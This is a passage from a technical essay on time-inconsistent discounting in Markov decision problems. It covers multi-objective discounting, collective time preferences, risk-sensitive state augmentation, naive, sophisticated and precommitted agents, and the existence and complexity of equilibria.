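White's taxi example shows why a discount factor might be small but not zero. The taxi receives a penalty for each step and each turn, and turns with a passenger on board carry a larger penalty. With a factor of 0 at the pick-up, the taxi approaches the passenger with as few turns as possible, ignoring which way it will face afterwards, and the total penalty for the trip is 8. With a factor of 0.1 at the pick-up and 0.99 elsewhere, the total falls to 7.7. When White attached the zero to the state of being at the pick-up point with the passenger, the taxi kept returning there and never delivered anyone, because each return seemed to cut off all later penalties.

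### Several objectives with different discount factors

An agent may also have several objectives discounted at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can work or play at every date. Work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, and play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted totals. The best plan is to play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.20. Working forever is worth 3.00, and playing forever is worth 1.00.

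If the agent recalculates at the next date, it again finds that it should play today and work from tomorrow. It therefore plays forever, which is the least valuable of these three plans. The problem has only one state, so no reward function on the original states can make the agent play once and then work. With a constant discount factor, such rewards would make some stationary policy optimal, and playing once and then working would beat both always playing and always working only if play were both better and worse than work.

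Pitis shows that this difficulty is general. He considers preferences over policies, including lotteries between them, and asks for a combined preference that meets four conditions:

- The agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so some numerical value represents them and the agent maximises its expectation.
- The agent is time consistent.
- If every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the combined preference.
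- The method works for any set of individual preferences, and every objective has some influence.

The first two conditions imply that the combined preference has a Bellman equation with a discount factor Γ that may depend on the state and action. The first and third imply, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, that the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values plus a constant. If preferences do not depend on the history, the weights w₁ and w₂ are the same everywhere.

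Now compare two continuations after the same action. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between them under the two objectives, judged at the next date. The immediate rewards cancel, so the combined difference today is

w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂.

According to the combined Bellman equation, it is also Γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂). The two expressions must be equal for every pair of continuations. A pair with Δ₂ = 0 and Δ₁ ≠ 0 gives Γ = γ₁, and one with Δ₁ = 0 and Δ₂ ≠ 0 gives Γ = γ₂. The two objectives must therefore have the same discount factor, which contradicts the requirement that the method work for any preferences.

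Suppose two objectives have equal weights and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and one continuation is better than another by 6 for the first objective and worse by 8 for the second. Today its advantage is 0.9 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 1.4. Tomorrow it is 6 − 8 = −2, so the agent switches to preferring the other continuation.

Pitis's remedy is to let the weights depend on the history. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's own discount factor. In the work and play example, the weights develop as follows:

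| Date | Weight of work | Weight of play | Ratio | Working now adds | Playing now adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 3.24 | 0.243 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.031 | 18.9 | 0.177 | 0.016 |

The agent plays at date 0 and works from date 1 on. After five steps, work has about 19 times the weight of play.

Storing the whole history in the state would also work, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Pitis's method stores only one number per objective. He divides each weight by Γ as he updates it, and the axioms do not fix its value. Setting Γ = 0.9 keeps the weight of work at 1 and multiplies the weight of play by 5/9 at each step. The choice of Γ doesn't change the ratios between the weights, so it doesn't affect how the agent ranks its options at any point. However, Pitis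 warns that choosing Γ is an ethical question if we want to compare values after different histories.

When each objective's discount factor is constant or depends only on the date, the date determines the weights, so knowing the date is enough for the agent in the example. The date is not enough when the factors depend on states or actions. Suppose that the factor for play is 0.5 after playing but 0.9 after working, that the factor for work is always 0.9, and that date 2 is the last. An agent that has worked twice gives both objectives a weight of 0.81, so it should play, which adds 0.405, rather than work, which adds 0.243. An agent that has worked once and played once gives play a weight of only 0.45. Playing then adds 0.225, while working still adds 0.243, so it should work.

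Under this remedy, the preferences at date 0 determine everything that follows. Pitis thinks this is hard to justify over long periods, especially if later decision makers belong to another generation. He proposes "historical discounting", which gives the updated weights a share η and a fresh set of weights the remaining 1−η. In his example, preferences shift over the first ten steps towards enjoying play only occasionally, and the values below are measured by the date-0 preferences. With η = 1, the agent plays once and works forever, which is worth 3.200. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. This is worth 3.105, so the first decision maker loses little. With η = 0, the agent plays for five steps at the start, and the value falls to 2.635.

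### Groups whose members discount differently

Economists found a similar conflict in groups that share a single stream of consumption, such as a household. In *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv prove that if the members' time preferences differ at all, every way of combining their utilities is time inconsistent unless it is inefficient or makes one member a dictator. In *Collective Time Preferences*, they derive the conflict even when everyone gets the same utility from consumption at each date, so it does not come from differences in taste.

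Suppose two members of a group get the same rewards but have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. If the group averages their values with equal weights, its schedule is (0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ)/2, which begins 1, 0.7, 0.53. From date 0, a reward of 13.5 at date 2 is worth 7.16, slightly more than a reward of 10 at date 1, which is worth 7. If the group averages their values again at date 1, with equal weights, the later reward is worth only 9.45, so the group takes the 10. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in the working-paper version of *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that adding up utilities always produces this kind of present bias. In their laboratory experiments, three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of others showed such a bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent.

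Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the impossibility depends on more than time consistency. Of Halevy's three properties, a group with mixed discount factors cannot have stationarity, but it can have time consistency if it gives up time invariance. Pitis's weights make the group time consistent in this way. At date 1 the two members have weights of 0.9 and 0.5 instead of equal weights. The reward of 10 then scores 10 × 1.4 = 14, and the later reward scores 13.5 × (0.81 + 0.25) = 14.31, so the group still waits. However, the impatient member loses influence with every step. Millner and Heal argue that the members' own choices cannot determine whether a group should be time consistent or time invariant.

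### When utility depends on the total

Some agents, such as those that dislike risk, maximise the expected value of U(G), where G is the total discounted reward and U is a non-linear utility function.

Suppose U is the square root, there is no discounting, and on the last date the agent can take 4 for certain or a coin flip between 0 and 10. With nothing collected so far, the certain reward gives √4 = 2 and the coin flip gives √10/2, or about 1.58, so the agent should take the 4. With 10 already collected, the certain reward gives √14, or about 3.74, and the coin flip gives (√10 + √20)/2, or about 3.82, so the agent should take the coin flip. The state and the date are the same, and only the reward collected so far differs.

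Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, solve such problems by adding the accumulated amount, y, to the state. They work mainly with costs, but the method is the same for rewards. The agent receives nothing until the end, when it gets U(y). The result is an ordinary decision problem in which each state is a pair of the original state and y, and backward induction solves it.

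With a constant discount factor, the state also includes the current discount weight, z, because the agent's final utility is U(y + z × the remaining return), where y is the amount collected so far. A change in z can change the agent's choice even when y stays the same. If the agent in the example has collected 1, it takes the certain reward when z = 1 (an expected utility of 2.24, against 2.16 for the gamble) but gambles when z = 0.1 (1.18 against 1.21). Since z depends only on the date, the agent needs to know the date and the amount collected.

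Some utility functions need less:

| Utility of the total, with a constant discount factor | What the agent must know besides the state |
|---|---|
| Linear | Nothing |
| Exponential | The discount weight z |
| Power or logarithm | The ratio y/z |
| Other functions, in general | Both y and z |

For an exponential utility, the amount collected, y, becomes a multiplier, e^(cy), which is the same for every continuation. For a power utility such as the square root, √(y + zG) factors into √z · √(y/z + G), so an agent with 1 collected at a weight of 0.1 chooses like an agent with 10 collected at full weight. In the example, both gamble.

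A betting game from Bäuerle and Rieder shows how the two kinds of utility differ. At even odds, with a 60 per cent chance of winning each round, a gambler with logarithmic utility bets 20 per cent of their capital, which means 20 euros out of 100 or 200 out of 1,000. A gambler with the exponential utility −e^(−0.01x), who may borrow, bets about 20 euros regardless of their capital.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) builds a more general method on the ratio y/z, called the stock. The method tracks the full probability distribution of the return, so it can handle criteria other than expected utility. Moghimi and colleagues explain that the stock is enough without the date only if multiplying every outcome by γ leaves the agent's ranking unchanged. They remove this condition by adding the date, and prove that the date and the stock together are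 enough for any discount schedule with positive weights that never increase, if the horizon is finite and known.

With a constant discount factor below 1, the remaining stakes shrink over time. A smooth utility function is almost linear over small stakes, so the agent's attitude to risk matters less and less. In *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) study policies that eventually become stationary in finite problems of this kind.

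### Time since an event and steps of unequal length

Sometimes the agent needs to know how much time has passed since an event, as well as the date. Suppose rewards have full weight until a new machine arrives, on an uncertain date. A reward that comes e steps after the arrival has a weight of 1/(1+e), perhaps because the machine may fail. At date 9, the agent can take 1 immediately or 1.5 at the next date. It takes the 1 if the machine has just arrived, but waits if the machine arrived at date 0. The state must include the machine's age, or record that it has not arrived.

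Counting steps also fails when steps take different amounts of time. In a semi-Markov decision problem, the agent stays in each state for a random period before the next transition. After three transitions, two hours or ten may have passed. If the discount weight at time T is 1/(1+kT), the agent needs to know T, because the number of transitions does not determine the remaining discount weights. With exponential weights e^(−αT) and linear utility, it needs neither T nor the number of transitions, since the elapsed time only rescales the value of everything that follows.

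Bhabak and Saha (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities*, combine random periods with non-linear utility. Their augmented state contains the original state, the elapsed time and the discounted cost so far. If the agent pays a cost at rate C from time T to time T+s, the accumulated cost rises by

(C/α) · [e^(−αT) − e^(−α(T+s))].

With C = 1 and α = 0.1 per hour, a stay of five hours adds about 3.22 if it starts after two hours, but only 1.45 if it starts after ten. As in discrete time, an agent with an exponential utility doesn't need to track the accumulated cost, but it still needs to track the elapsed time.

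### A test for the added variable

In all these cases, an added variable is sufficient if the objective fixed at date 0 ranks continuations in the same order after any two histories that end in the same state with the same value of the variable. The ranking must cover all possible continuations, including those that involve chance.

Let U(h,c) be the value of a complete run with history h and continuation c. If the agent maximises expected value, two histories h and h′ give the same ranking exactly when

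U(h,c) = p · U(h′,c) + q for every c,

where p is positive and neither p nor q depends on c. This is the standard result that an expected-utility scale is unique up to its unit and its zero point. With an ordinary discounted return, rewards already collected affect only q, and a common discount weight affects only p, so the agent can ignore both when it chooses what to do next.

At the hut, for example, the path taken changes p and q but not the choice between 10 and 4. The original state therefore passes the test, which compares continuations after only one history at a time. A description with a constant γ still needs the product m, because its rewards must also compare what follows the safe path with what follows the risky one, and that comparison depends on the scale.

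The whole history is always a sufficient variable, though it may be too large to use. Bäuerle and Rieder trace the search for a smaller one to 1977 work by David Kreps. Kreps allowed utility to depend on the whole history and introduced a "summary space" to hold the part that still mattered.

The agent must also be able to update the variable after each step without the full history. The smallest sufficient variable always allows this. It records only how the agent ranks its possible continuations, and that ranking covers plans that differ only after a particular next action and state. Once that action and state occur, the agent can get the new ranking from the old one.

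## Agents whose preferences change as time passes

So far the agent has judged its plans from date 0, and adding variables to the state was enough to turn its objective into an ordinary decision problem. This is not enough for an agent that has an inconsistent kernel and re-evaluates its plans at every date, because its objective differs from one date to the next. Economists often treat such an agent as a series of decision makers, or "selves". The date-τ self chooses the action at date τ and ranks plans by the weights D(τ,t).

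### Why one reward function cannot represent every self

In the gym example, no rewards on states that include the date can fit the preferences of both the date-0 self and the date-1 self. The reason applies generally, whatever else we add to the state.

Suppose that an ordinary decision problem represents every self, so that its values at each date rank the available plans as the self at that date does. Its states may include the whole history, and its discount factors may be any positive numbers. Now compare two plans that differ only in what the agent does after one particular history h, which ends at date t. Everything before h contributes the same amount to both plans, and so does every run that never reaches h. At an earlier date τ, the values of the two plans therefore differ by

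p · Γ · (V₁ − V₂),

where p is the probability of reaching h, Γ is the product of the discount factors on the way, and V₁ and V₂ are the values of the two continuations at h. If p is positive, the plan with the better continuation at h is also the better plan at τ. The date-τ self and the date-t self must therefore agree about the continuations. With an inconsistent kernel, they disagree in some environment, and no ordinary problem can represent both of them there.

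More information in the state doesn't help, because the selves disagree even when they have the same information.

### Adding the evaluation date to the state

One reply is that the state should include both the date t and the evaluation date τ. The states are then triples (s,t,τ), with the reward [D(τ,t)/γ^(t−τ)] · R(s,a,s′). The effect depends on how τ changes during a run.

If τ stays fixed, a run that starts with τ = 0 never reaches a state with τ = 1, so the enlarged problem is a collection of separate problems, one for each self. In the gym example, buying and exercising is optimal for the date-0 self, and going home is optimal for the date-1 self. Solving these problems separately does not determine what the person does at date 1.

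If τ advances with the date, it always equals t and adds no information. Every reward then has the weight D(t,t) = 1, so the agent is an ordinary exponential discounter with factor γ, and its kernel no longer has any effect. With γ = 1/2, for example, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5, but the date-0 self values it at 1.

A third option is to let the reward depend on the state from which the agent evaluates it, as well as on the later state in which it arrives. The evaluation state is updated whenever the agent reconsiders. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) studies objectives of this kind in continuous time. If the state includes a clock, non-exponential discounting is a special case, because the evaluation state then includes the evaluation date.

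Adding a clock to the state removes explicit time dependence from an ordinary problem. When the agent's preferences change over time, it turns an inconsistency between dates into one between states. The solution also needs more than one value function. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo use a family of continuation values, one for each state from which the agent might evaluate.

Their main example involves no discounting. Each government wants the national debt to end up near the level it inherited, so the target changes from one government to the next as the debt drifts. Adjusting the debt is costly. The expected cost, judged from the start, is lower for a government that allows for its successors' targets than for one that assumes they will share its own, and the gap widens as the penalty for missing the target rises.

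### Precommitted, naive and sophisticated agents

An inconsistent agent's preferences don't settle what it does. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of policy, which all reduce to ordinary optimality under exponential discounting:

- A precommitted agent finds the plan that is best from date 0 and follows it to the end.
- A naive agent finds the best plan from the current date and takes its first action, without considering that it may later abandon the plan. It repeats this at every date.
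- A sophisticated agent takes the action that is best for its current self, given what its later selves will actually do.

In the gym example, they behave as follows:

| Agent | Date 0 | Date 1 | Value from date 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Buys the membership | Exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Buys the membership | Goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | Has already gone home | 0 |

The sophisticated agent knows it would still go home at date 1 if it had a membership. It would lose 1 by buying and gain nothing, so it doesn't buy. The rewriting from date 0 reproduces only the precommitted agent.

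Foresight helps in this example, but it can also do harm. Suppose an agent can collect a single reward, worth 5 at date 0, 9 at date 1, 16 at date 2 or 30 at date 3. It discounts hyperbolically by delay with k = 1. The precommitted agent waits for the 30, which is worth 7.5 when valued from date 0. The naive agent also plans to wait, but at date 2 it takes the 16 because the 30 is then worth only 15. Valued from date 0, the 16 is worth 5.33.

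The sophisticated agent foresees that it would make this choice at date 2. So its date-1 self would take the 9, because waiting would bring only the 16, which is worth 8 at date 1. Its date-0 self foresees that too, and takes the 5 because the 9 is worth only 4.5 at date 0. Judged from date 0, the sophisticated agent does worse than the naive one. O'Donoghue and Rabin analysed such cases in 1999.

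Skalse and Abate prove that every episodic problem has a deterministic policy of each of the three kinds, whatever the discount function. The naive and sophisticated policies can also be stationary, because the agents discount rewards by delay and so have the same preferences in a given state at every date.

A precommitted policy may have to depend on the date. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent starts at a counter or one step away from it. At the counter it can take 1 immediately or 1.6 at the next date. With k = 1, a precommitted agent that starts at the counter takes the 1, because the 1.6 is worth only 0.8. If it starts one step away, it arrives at date 1. Discounted to date 0, the 1 is then worth 0.5 and the 1.6 is worth 0.53, so it waits. The naive and sophisticated agents take the 1 in both cases. Adding the date to the state makes the precommitted policy stationary too.

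### Should the first self decide?

Judged by the preferences at date 0, the precommitted agent always does at least as well as the other two. This follows from the definition, so it is a reason to favour the precommitted policy only if those preferences should take some priority over later ones.

Strotz considered two responses for a person who foresees the conflict. One is to bind the later self, for instance by agreeing to a penalty for missing a session. The other is to choose the best plan among those the person will actually carry out. Strotz called this consistent planning, and it is now the standard account of the sophisticated agent. Both responses assume that an unbound later self will follow its own preferences.

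The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected that assumption in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In his account of "resolute choice", a rational agent can carry out a plan because it adopted that plan earlier, without any outside device to bind it. He denied that an agent in the middle of a plan must choose as it would if the remaining steps were a new problem. His main argument was practical, that the resolute agent ends up better off. If a binding contract for the gym costs 0.5, the sophisticated agent who signs it gets 0.5, as valued at date 0, while the resolute agent gets the full 1 because it needs no contract.

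The argument is strongest when every self gains. Suppose a person can exercise on each of four days, dates 0 to 3. Each session takes an effort of 16 that day and gives a benefit of 30 the next. With k = 1, a session is worth −16 + 15 = −1 to the self that does it, so the last self skips its session. The self before it cannot change that, so it skips too, and by the same reasoning a sophisticated agent never exercises. Yet every self prefers four sessions to none. The full programme is worth about 5.2 at date 0. At dates 1, 2 and 3, the rest of the programme, including the benefit received that day from the previous session, is worth 33.2, 31 and 29.

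The original gym example gives weaker support because the date-1 self would be better off at home. Exercising does not benefit both selves, so the case for it depends on the earlier self's authority.

That authority is hard to defend if the choice of starting date is arbitrary. If the benefit of exercise is reduced to 25, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 8.33 = −0.67 from date 0, so the precommitted agent stays at home. If the same person had considered the plan one date earlier, the weights would have been 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the plan would have been worth −0.5 − 5.33 + 6.25 = 0.42, so the precommitted policy would have included going to the gym. Any argument for obeying the date-0 self because it came first supports obeying the earlier self even more strongly.

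Another objection is that a person who exercises because of a resolution must place some value on keeping it. If keeping the resolution is worth 2 on the day, exercising is worth −14 + 15 = 1 at date 1, and the sophisticated agent exercises too. The dispute is therefore partly about what to count as a reward. A defender of resolute choice can answer that the resolution gives a reason to act without being a further pleasure, so no added reward describes it properly.

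The dispute matters less for a designed agent, because its designer can avoid it by choosing a consistent kernel, as Lattimore and Hutter advise. People usually cannot choose their kernel. For them, the first self's claim seems to me strongest where the later selves also benefit from the plan, and weak where the plan simply overrules them.

### What a naive agent can lose

Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that never collects a reward because it keeps changing its plan. It counts rewards at the current date and the next one in full, and ignores later ones. It can collect a single reward at any date, and the reward grows from 1/2 at date 0 to 2/3 at date 1, 3/4 at date 2 and so on. At date 0 it plans to wait one step and collect 2/3. At date 1 it plans to wait one more step and collect 3/4, and it keeps postponing in the same way at every later date.

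Every self in this example has a best plan, which is to collect at the next date, yet the agent ends up with nothing. In the earlier example of an undiscounted agent that waits forever, there was no best plan. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 would collect 3/4 at date 2, which is worth about 0.61 when discounted to date 0.

Such losses need a kernel that is far from consistent. The bound described earlier limits the naive agent's loss, judged from date 0, by adding up the distances between successive schedules. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting by delay shows how it works. We first multiply the date-τ schedule by δ^τ, which changes none of that self's choices. Two successive schedules then differ only at date τ+1, by (1−β)δ^(τ+1). These differences add up to

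(1−β) · δ/(1−δ).

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the loss with δ = 0.9 and β = 0.99 is at most 0.09. A reward of 1 at every date would be worth 9.91, so an agent with a present bias of 1 per cent loses less than 1 per cent of the most it could get. With β = 0.6, the bound is 3.6 out of a possible 6.4, which guarantees little. For the agent that postpones forever, each pair of successive schedules differs by 1, which already exceeds the 2/3 at stake.

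Lattimore and Hutter also show that the bound can't be improved much. In their example, each self ignores the reward at its own date and gives the same small weight to every later reward before a final date. The agent can start a stream of rewards just below 1, or wait a step and start a very slightly better one. The current self loses nothing by waiting, because it ignores the reward it gives up. The agent therefore waits until hardly any dates remain, and its loss is almost as large as the bound allows.

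### Backward induction for a sophisticated agent

If a problem has an end date, we can find a sophisticated policy by starting with the last self and working backwards. Ordinary backward induction keeps one number for each state, the value of continuing from there, but a sophisticated agent needs more than that. With k = 1, the date-1 self assigns a value of 1 to both an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 at the next date. The date-0 self values these at 1/2 and 2/3, and it can't recover that difference from the date-1 values.

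The procedure therefore has to keep the expected reward at each delay. Let mₜ(s,u) be the expected reward u steps after the agent reaches state s at date t, given what the later selves do. If the date-t self takes action a, then

mₜ(s,0) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) R(s,a,s′),
mₜ(s,u) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) mₜ₊₁(s′,u−1) for u ≥ 1.

The self at date t chooses the action that maximizes D(t,t)mₜ(s,0) + D(t,t+1)mₜ(s,1) + …, and we store the expected rewards for that action before moving back one date.

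In the gym example, exercising at date 1 gives the list (−16, 30), which is worth −1 to the date-1 self. Going home gives (0), which is worth more, so we store (0). At date 0, buying gives (−1, 0), which is worth −1, and going home gives (0), so the agent goes home. With T dates left, the procedure stores up to T numbers for each state instead of one.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting needs only two value functions. To the current self, the total for all future rewards is β times an exponentially discounted sum. Let Wₜ(s) be the exponentially discounted value, without β, of what the agent will actually do from state s at date t. The date-t self chooses the action that maximises

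Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + βδWₜ₊₁(s′)].

We use the value with β to find the best action. We then compute Wₜ(s) for that action from the same formula without β and pass Wₜ(s) back to the previous date.

Mixing up the two leads to mistakes. Take β = 1/2 and δ = 1, and let the benefit of exercise be 34. At date 1, exercising is worth −16 + 17 = 1, so the agent exercises, and W is −16 + 34 = 18. At date 0, buying is worth −1 + 18/2 = 8. If we had carried the 1 back to date 0 instead of the 18, we would have valued buying at −0.5 and wrongly predicted that the agent would stay at home.

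Ties create a difficulty that ordinary problems don't have. Suppose the date-1 self in the first example of this part is indifferent between 1 immediately and 2 at the next date, and the date-0 self can take 0.6 and stop before that choice arises. If the date-1 self would take the 1, continuing is worth 0.5 at date 0, so the agent takes the 0.6. If the date-1 self would wait for the 2, continuing is worth 0.67, so the agent continues. Both policies are sophisticated, but they have different values at date 0.

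A half-and-half mixture of the two is not sophisticated. Under the mixture, continuing would be worth about 0.58, so the date-0 self should always take the 0.6, but it does so only half the time. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with hyperbolic discounting, and they get a unique policy by requiring each self to choose with equal probability among its best actions. In the example, that policy takes the 0.6.

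### Why changing the schedule is not enough

A sophisticated agent is not always an ordinary maximiser with some other discount schedule, as a counterexample from Lattimore and Hutter shows. After rescaling, the agent's date-0 self gives weights of 1, 1/2 and 1 to rewards at dates 0, 1 and 2, and its date-1 self gives weights of 1 and 1/3 to rewards at dates 1 and 2.

At date 0 the agent can take 4 and stop, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at date 1 and stop, or take 1 at date 1 and 3 at date 2. The date-1 self prefers to stop, since 3 is more than 1 + 3/3 = 2. The date-0 self therefore values continuing at 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 and takes the 4 instead.

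If the reward for stopping at date 1 falls from 3 to 1, the date-1 self no longer stops. Continuing is then worth 1 + 1/2 + 3 = 4.5 to the date-0 self, so the agent continues. Lowering a reward on the continuing branch has therefore made the agent choose that branch. A maximiser with a single schedule of non-negative weights could make both choices only if it was indifferent and broke the tie differently each time, because lowering a reward on a branch can't make that branch more attractive.

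Lattimore and Hutter combine the two versions into one environment, where a coin flip decides which one the agent faces. Ties aside, no schedule makes an ordinary agent act as the sophisticated one does in both versions. Their example changes only the schedule, not the rewards.

### Equilibria without an end date

A sophisticated policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium among the selves, meaning that no self can gain by changing only its own action, whatever has happened before. If the problem never ends, there is no last self from which to work backwards, so it is less obvious that an equilibrium exists.

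Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists by cutting the problem off at later and later dates. Each shortened problem has an equilibrium. Some sequence of these equilibria converges date by date, and its limit is an equilibrium of the full problem. The proof uses the same assumptions as their argument that an optimal policy exists.

Their agent that postpones forever shows that the equilibrium need not be unique. If the next self will collect the reward, the current self prefers to wait for the larger amount. If the next self will wait, the current self collects now, because any later reward falls outside its two-date window. The selves must therefore alternate between collecting and waiting. In one equilibrium, the selves at even dates collect, and the agent gets 1/2 at date 0. In the other, the selves at odd dates collect, and the agent gets 2/3 at date 1.

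A distant deadline would select one of the two. If the last chance to collect is at date N, the self at that date collects, the one before it waits, and the choices alternate back to date 0. The agent therefore collects immediately if N is even and waits if N is odd. Moving the deadline from date 1,000 to date 1,001 changes the first action, even though no self looks more than one step ahead.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self, because it moves first, could choose the equilibrium it prefers and get the 2/3. This works only if the later selves go along with the choice. Lattimore and Hutter also note that it is not always philosophically clear that players should follow such an equilibrium.

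### When an equilibrium needs a clock or a coin

The alternating policies depend on the date, or on something that reveals it. If the state contains neither, a deterministic equilibrium may not exist. For example, a gym member might be able to exercise once, on any date. Exercising takes an effort of 16 and gives a benefit of 44 one step later. With k = 1, exercising now is worth −16 + 22 = 6, exercising at the next date is worth 6.67, exercising the date after that is worth 5.67, and never exercising is worth 0.

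The state is the same at every date until the member exercises, so a deterministic stationary policy must either exercise immediately or never. Neither policy is an equilibrium, because the current self prefers to leave exercising to the next self if later selves would do it at the first opportunity, and prefers to exercise now if they never would.

Adding the date to the state solves this problem by letting the selves coordinate, although their preferences still conflict. The selves at even dates can exercise while those at odd dates wait, or the reverse. Randomising also works. If each self exercises with a probability of about 57 per cent, waiting and exercising now are both worth 6 to the current self, so no self has a reason to change.

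Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, prove that randomised stationary equilibria exist for problems with finitely many states, a continuous range of actions, and rewards and transition probabilities that change smoothly enough with the action. They also assume that discounting depends only on delay and that the discount weights have a finite sum, which excludes the plain hyperbolic schedule.

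The proof first adds a small bonus for randomness. Each self then has a unique best response, which gives more probability to better actions and changes continuously with what the later selves do. By a fixed-point theorem, some policy is therefore the best response to itself. As the bonus shrinks to zero, these policies approach an equilibrium of the original problem. Bayraktar and colleagues suggest computing equilibria the same way, but leave open whether repeated best responses converge.

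In one of their continuous-time examples, a small change in value reverses the agent's choice. The agent can move between a poor state and a rich one, and leaving the poor state at full speed carries a penalty of 0.875. If its later selves would stay in the poor state, leaving is worth about 0.880, so the current self leaves. If they would leave, it is worth about 0.871, so the current self stays. An exponential discounter does not need to randomise, because some deterministic policy always does as well as the best randomised one.

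Quasi-hyperbolic discounting again allows a stronger result. Bayraktar and colleagues report that Anna Jaśkiewicz and Andrzej Nowak used its link with an exponentially discounted problem to find equilibria that mix at most two actions in each state.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, study computation for one particular kernel,

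D(τ,t) = g(τ)^(t−τ).

Each self discounts exponentially, but the factor g(τ) may differ between selves. This differs from hyperbolic discounting by delay and from the date-indexed discounting in the earlier Bellman equation, where the selves agree.

For example, suppose the date-0 self has a discount factor of 0.95 and the date-1 self has a factor of 0.75. The date-0 self prefers 110 at date 4 to 100 at date 3, but the date-1 self prefers the 100. In another example, the first self has a factor of 0.1 and all later selves have 0.8. In equilibrium, the first self takes an action that would not be optimal for an agent that kept either factor throughout. It would like to stay where it is, but its successor would then move on and collect nothing at the next step, so it accepts 4 immediately and 3 at every later date.

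Gan and colleagues construct an equilibrium that eventually uses the same policy at every date, provided g(τ) converges to a factor that is not "degenerate". A factor is degenerate if two policies are both optimal under it but have different values under some other factor. In Carmon's earlier choice between staying for 6 per step and moving to a place that gives 8, the factor 0.75 is degenerate. If g(τ) kept crossing 0.75 as it converged, the best policy for a constant factor equal to g(τ) would keep switching between staying and moving. A finite problem has only finitely many degenerate factors, so if g(τ) converges to any other factor, the best policy stops changing after some date T. The algorithm then works backwards from T, keeping separate values for each self, in a number of steps proportional to T² times the number of states.

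Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so the worst-case time grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. This holds even if g(τ) is a constant γ up to a date T and 0 afterwards. The result relies on writing T in binary, which takes only about 20 digits for a date of one million. The problem is no longer EXPTIME-hard if the description has to grow in proportion to T.

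The difficulty seems to come more from the deadline than from the conflict between selves. The proof adds a large immediate reward, followed by a large penalty, to every state. Selves with a factor of 0 take the reward, and the earlier selves avoid it. For those earlier selves, who all have the same factor γ, the problem is equivalent to an ordinary one with a fixed deadline. Mahsa Shirmohammadi and colleagues showed in 2019 that finding the first action in such a problem is EXPTIME-complete when the deadline is written in binary. A consistent agent with a distant deadline can therefore face the same difficulty.

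An approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, requires only that no self can gain more than ε by changing its own action. Gan and colleagues show that one exists whenever g(τ) converges, even to a degenerate factor. Their algorithm finds a date after which g(τ) hardly changes, treats it as constant from then on, and works backwards. Ignoring distant rewards would not be enough, because infinitely many selves would remain and each one's choice depends on the choices of later selves. If the limit of g(τ) is below 1 by a known margin, the running time depends mainly on how soon g(τ) settles.

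## Consistent agents that behave like inconsistent ones

No ordinary decision problem can represent the preferences of every self of an inconsistent agent, but one can still have an optimal policy that matches what the agent does. This equivalence compares only actions, so it is the weakest of the four described earlier and very easy to achieve.

### Rewards for obedience

For any deterministic policy, there is a reward function that makes it the only optimal policy for an agent with a constant discount factor between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for each action that follows the policy and 0 for every other action, so the agent does best only by following the policy at every step. If the policy depends on the date or the history, the state has to include that information.

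For example, the naive gym member buys a membership at date 0 and goes home at date 1. An ordinary agent does the same if it gets a reward of 1 for buying and another 1 for then going home. These rewards don't depend on the effort of 16 or the benefit of 30. We could construct matching rewards in the same way for a person who had chosen every action in advance by rolling dice, so we can't learn anything about why someone acts as they do from the fact that a matching reward exists.

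A randomised policy is slightly harder to fit with a reward. An ordinary agent has a reason to randomise only between equally good actions, so a randomised policy can be optimal but never uniquely optimal. The simplest reward that makes it optimal is 0 everywhere. Skalse and Abate point out that under this reward every policy is precommitted, naive and sophisticated at the same time.

Rewards for obedience also fail when the environment changes. If the benefit of exercise rises from 30 to 40, the hyperbolic gym member values exercising at −16 + 20 = 4 and goes to the gym. The ordinary agent still gets a reward of 1 for going home, so it goes home. A matching reward is more informative if we can write it down without first knowing the behaviour, or if it still works when the environment changes.

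### An equivalent problem built from the equilibrium

Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, proved that every inconsistent problem in their framework that has an equilibrium corresponds to an ordinary problem with the same value function and behaviour. This general result at first looks much stronger than it is. The paper continues earlier work by Björk and Murgoci in discrete time, where the construction is easier to see.

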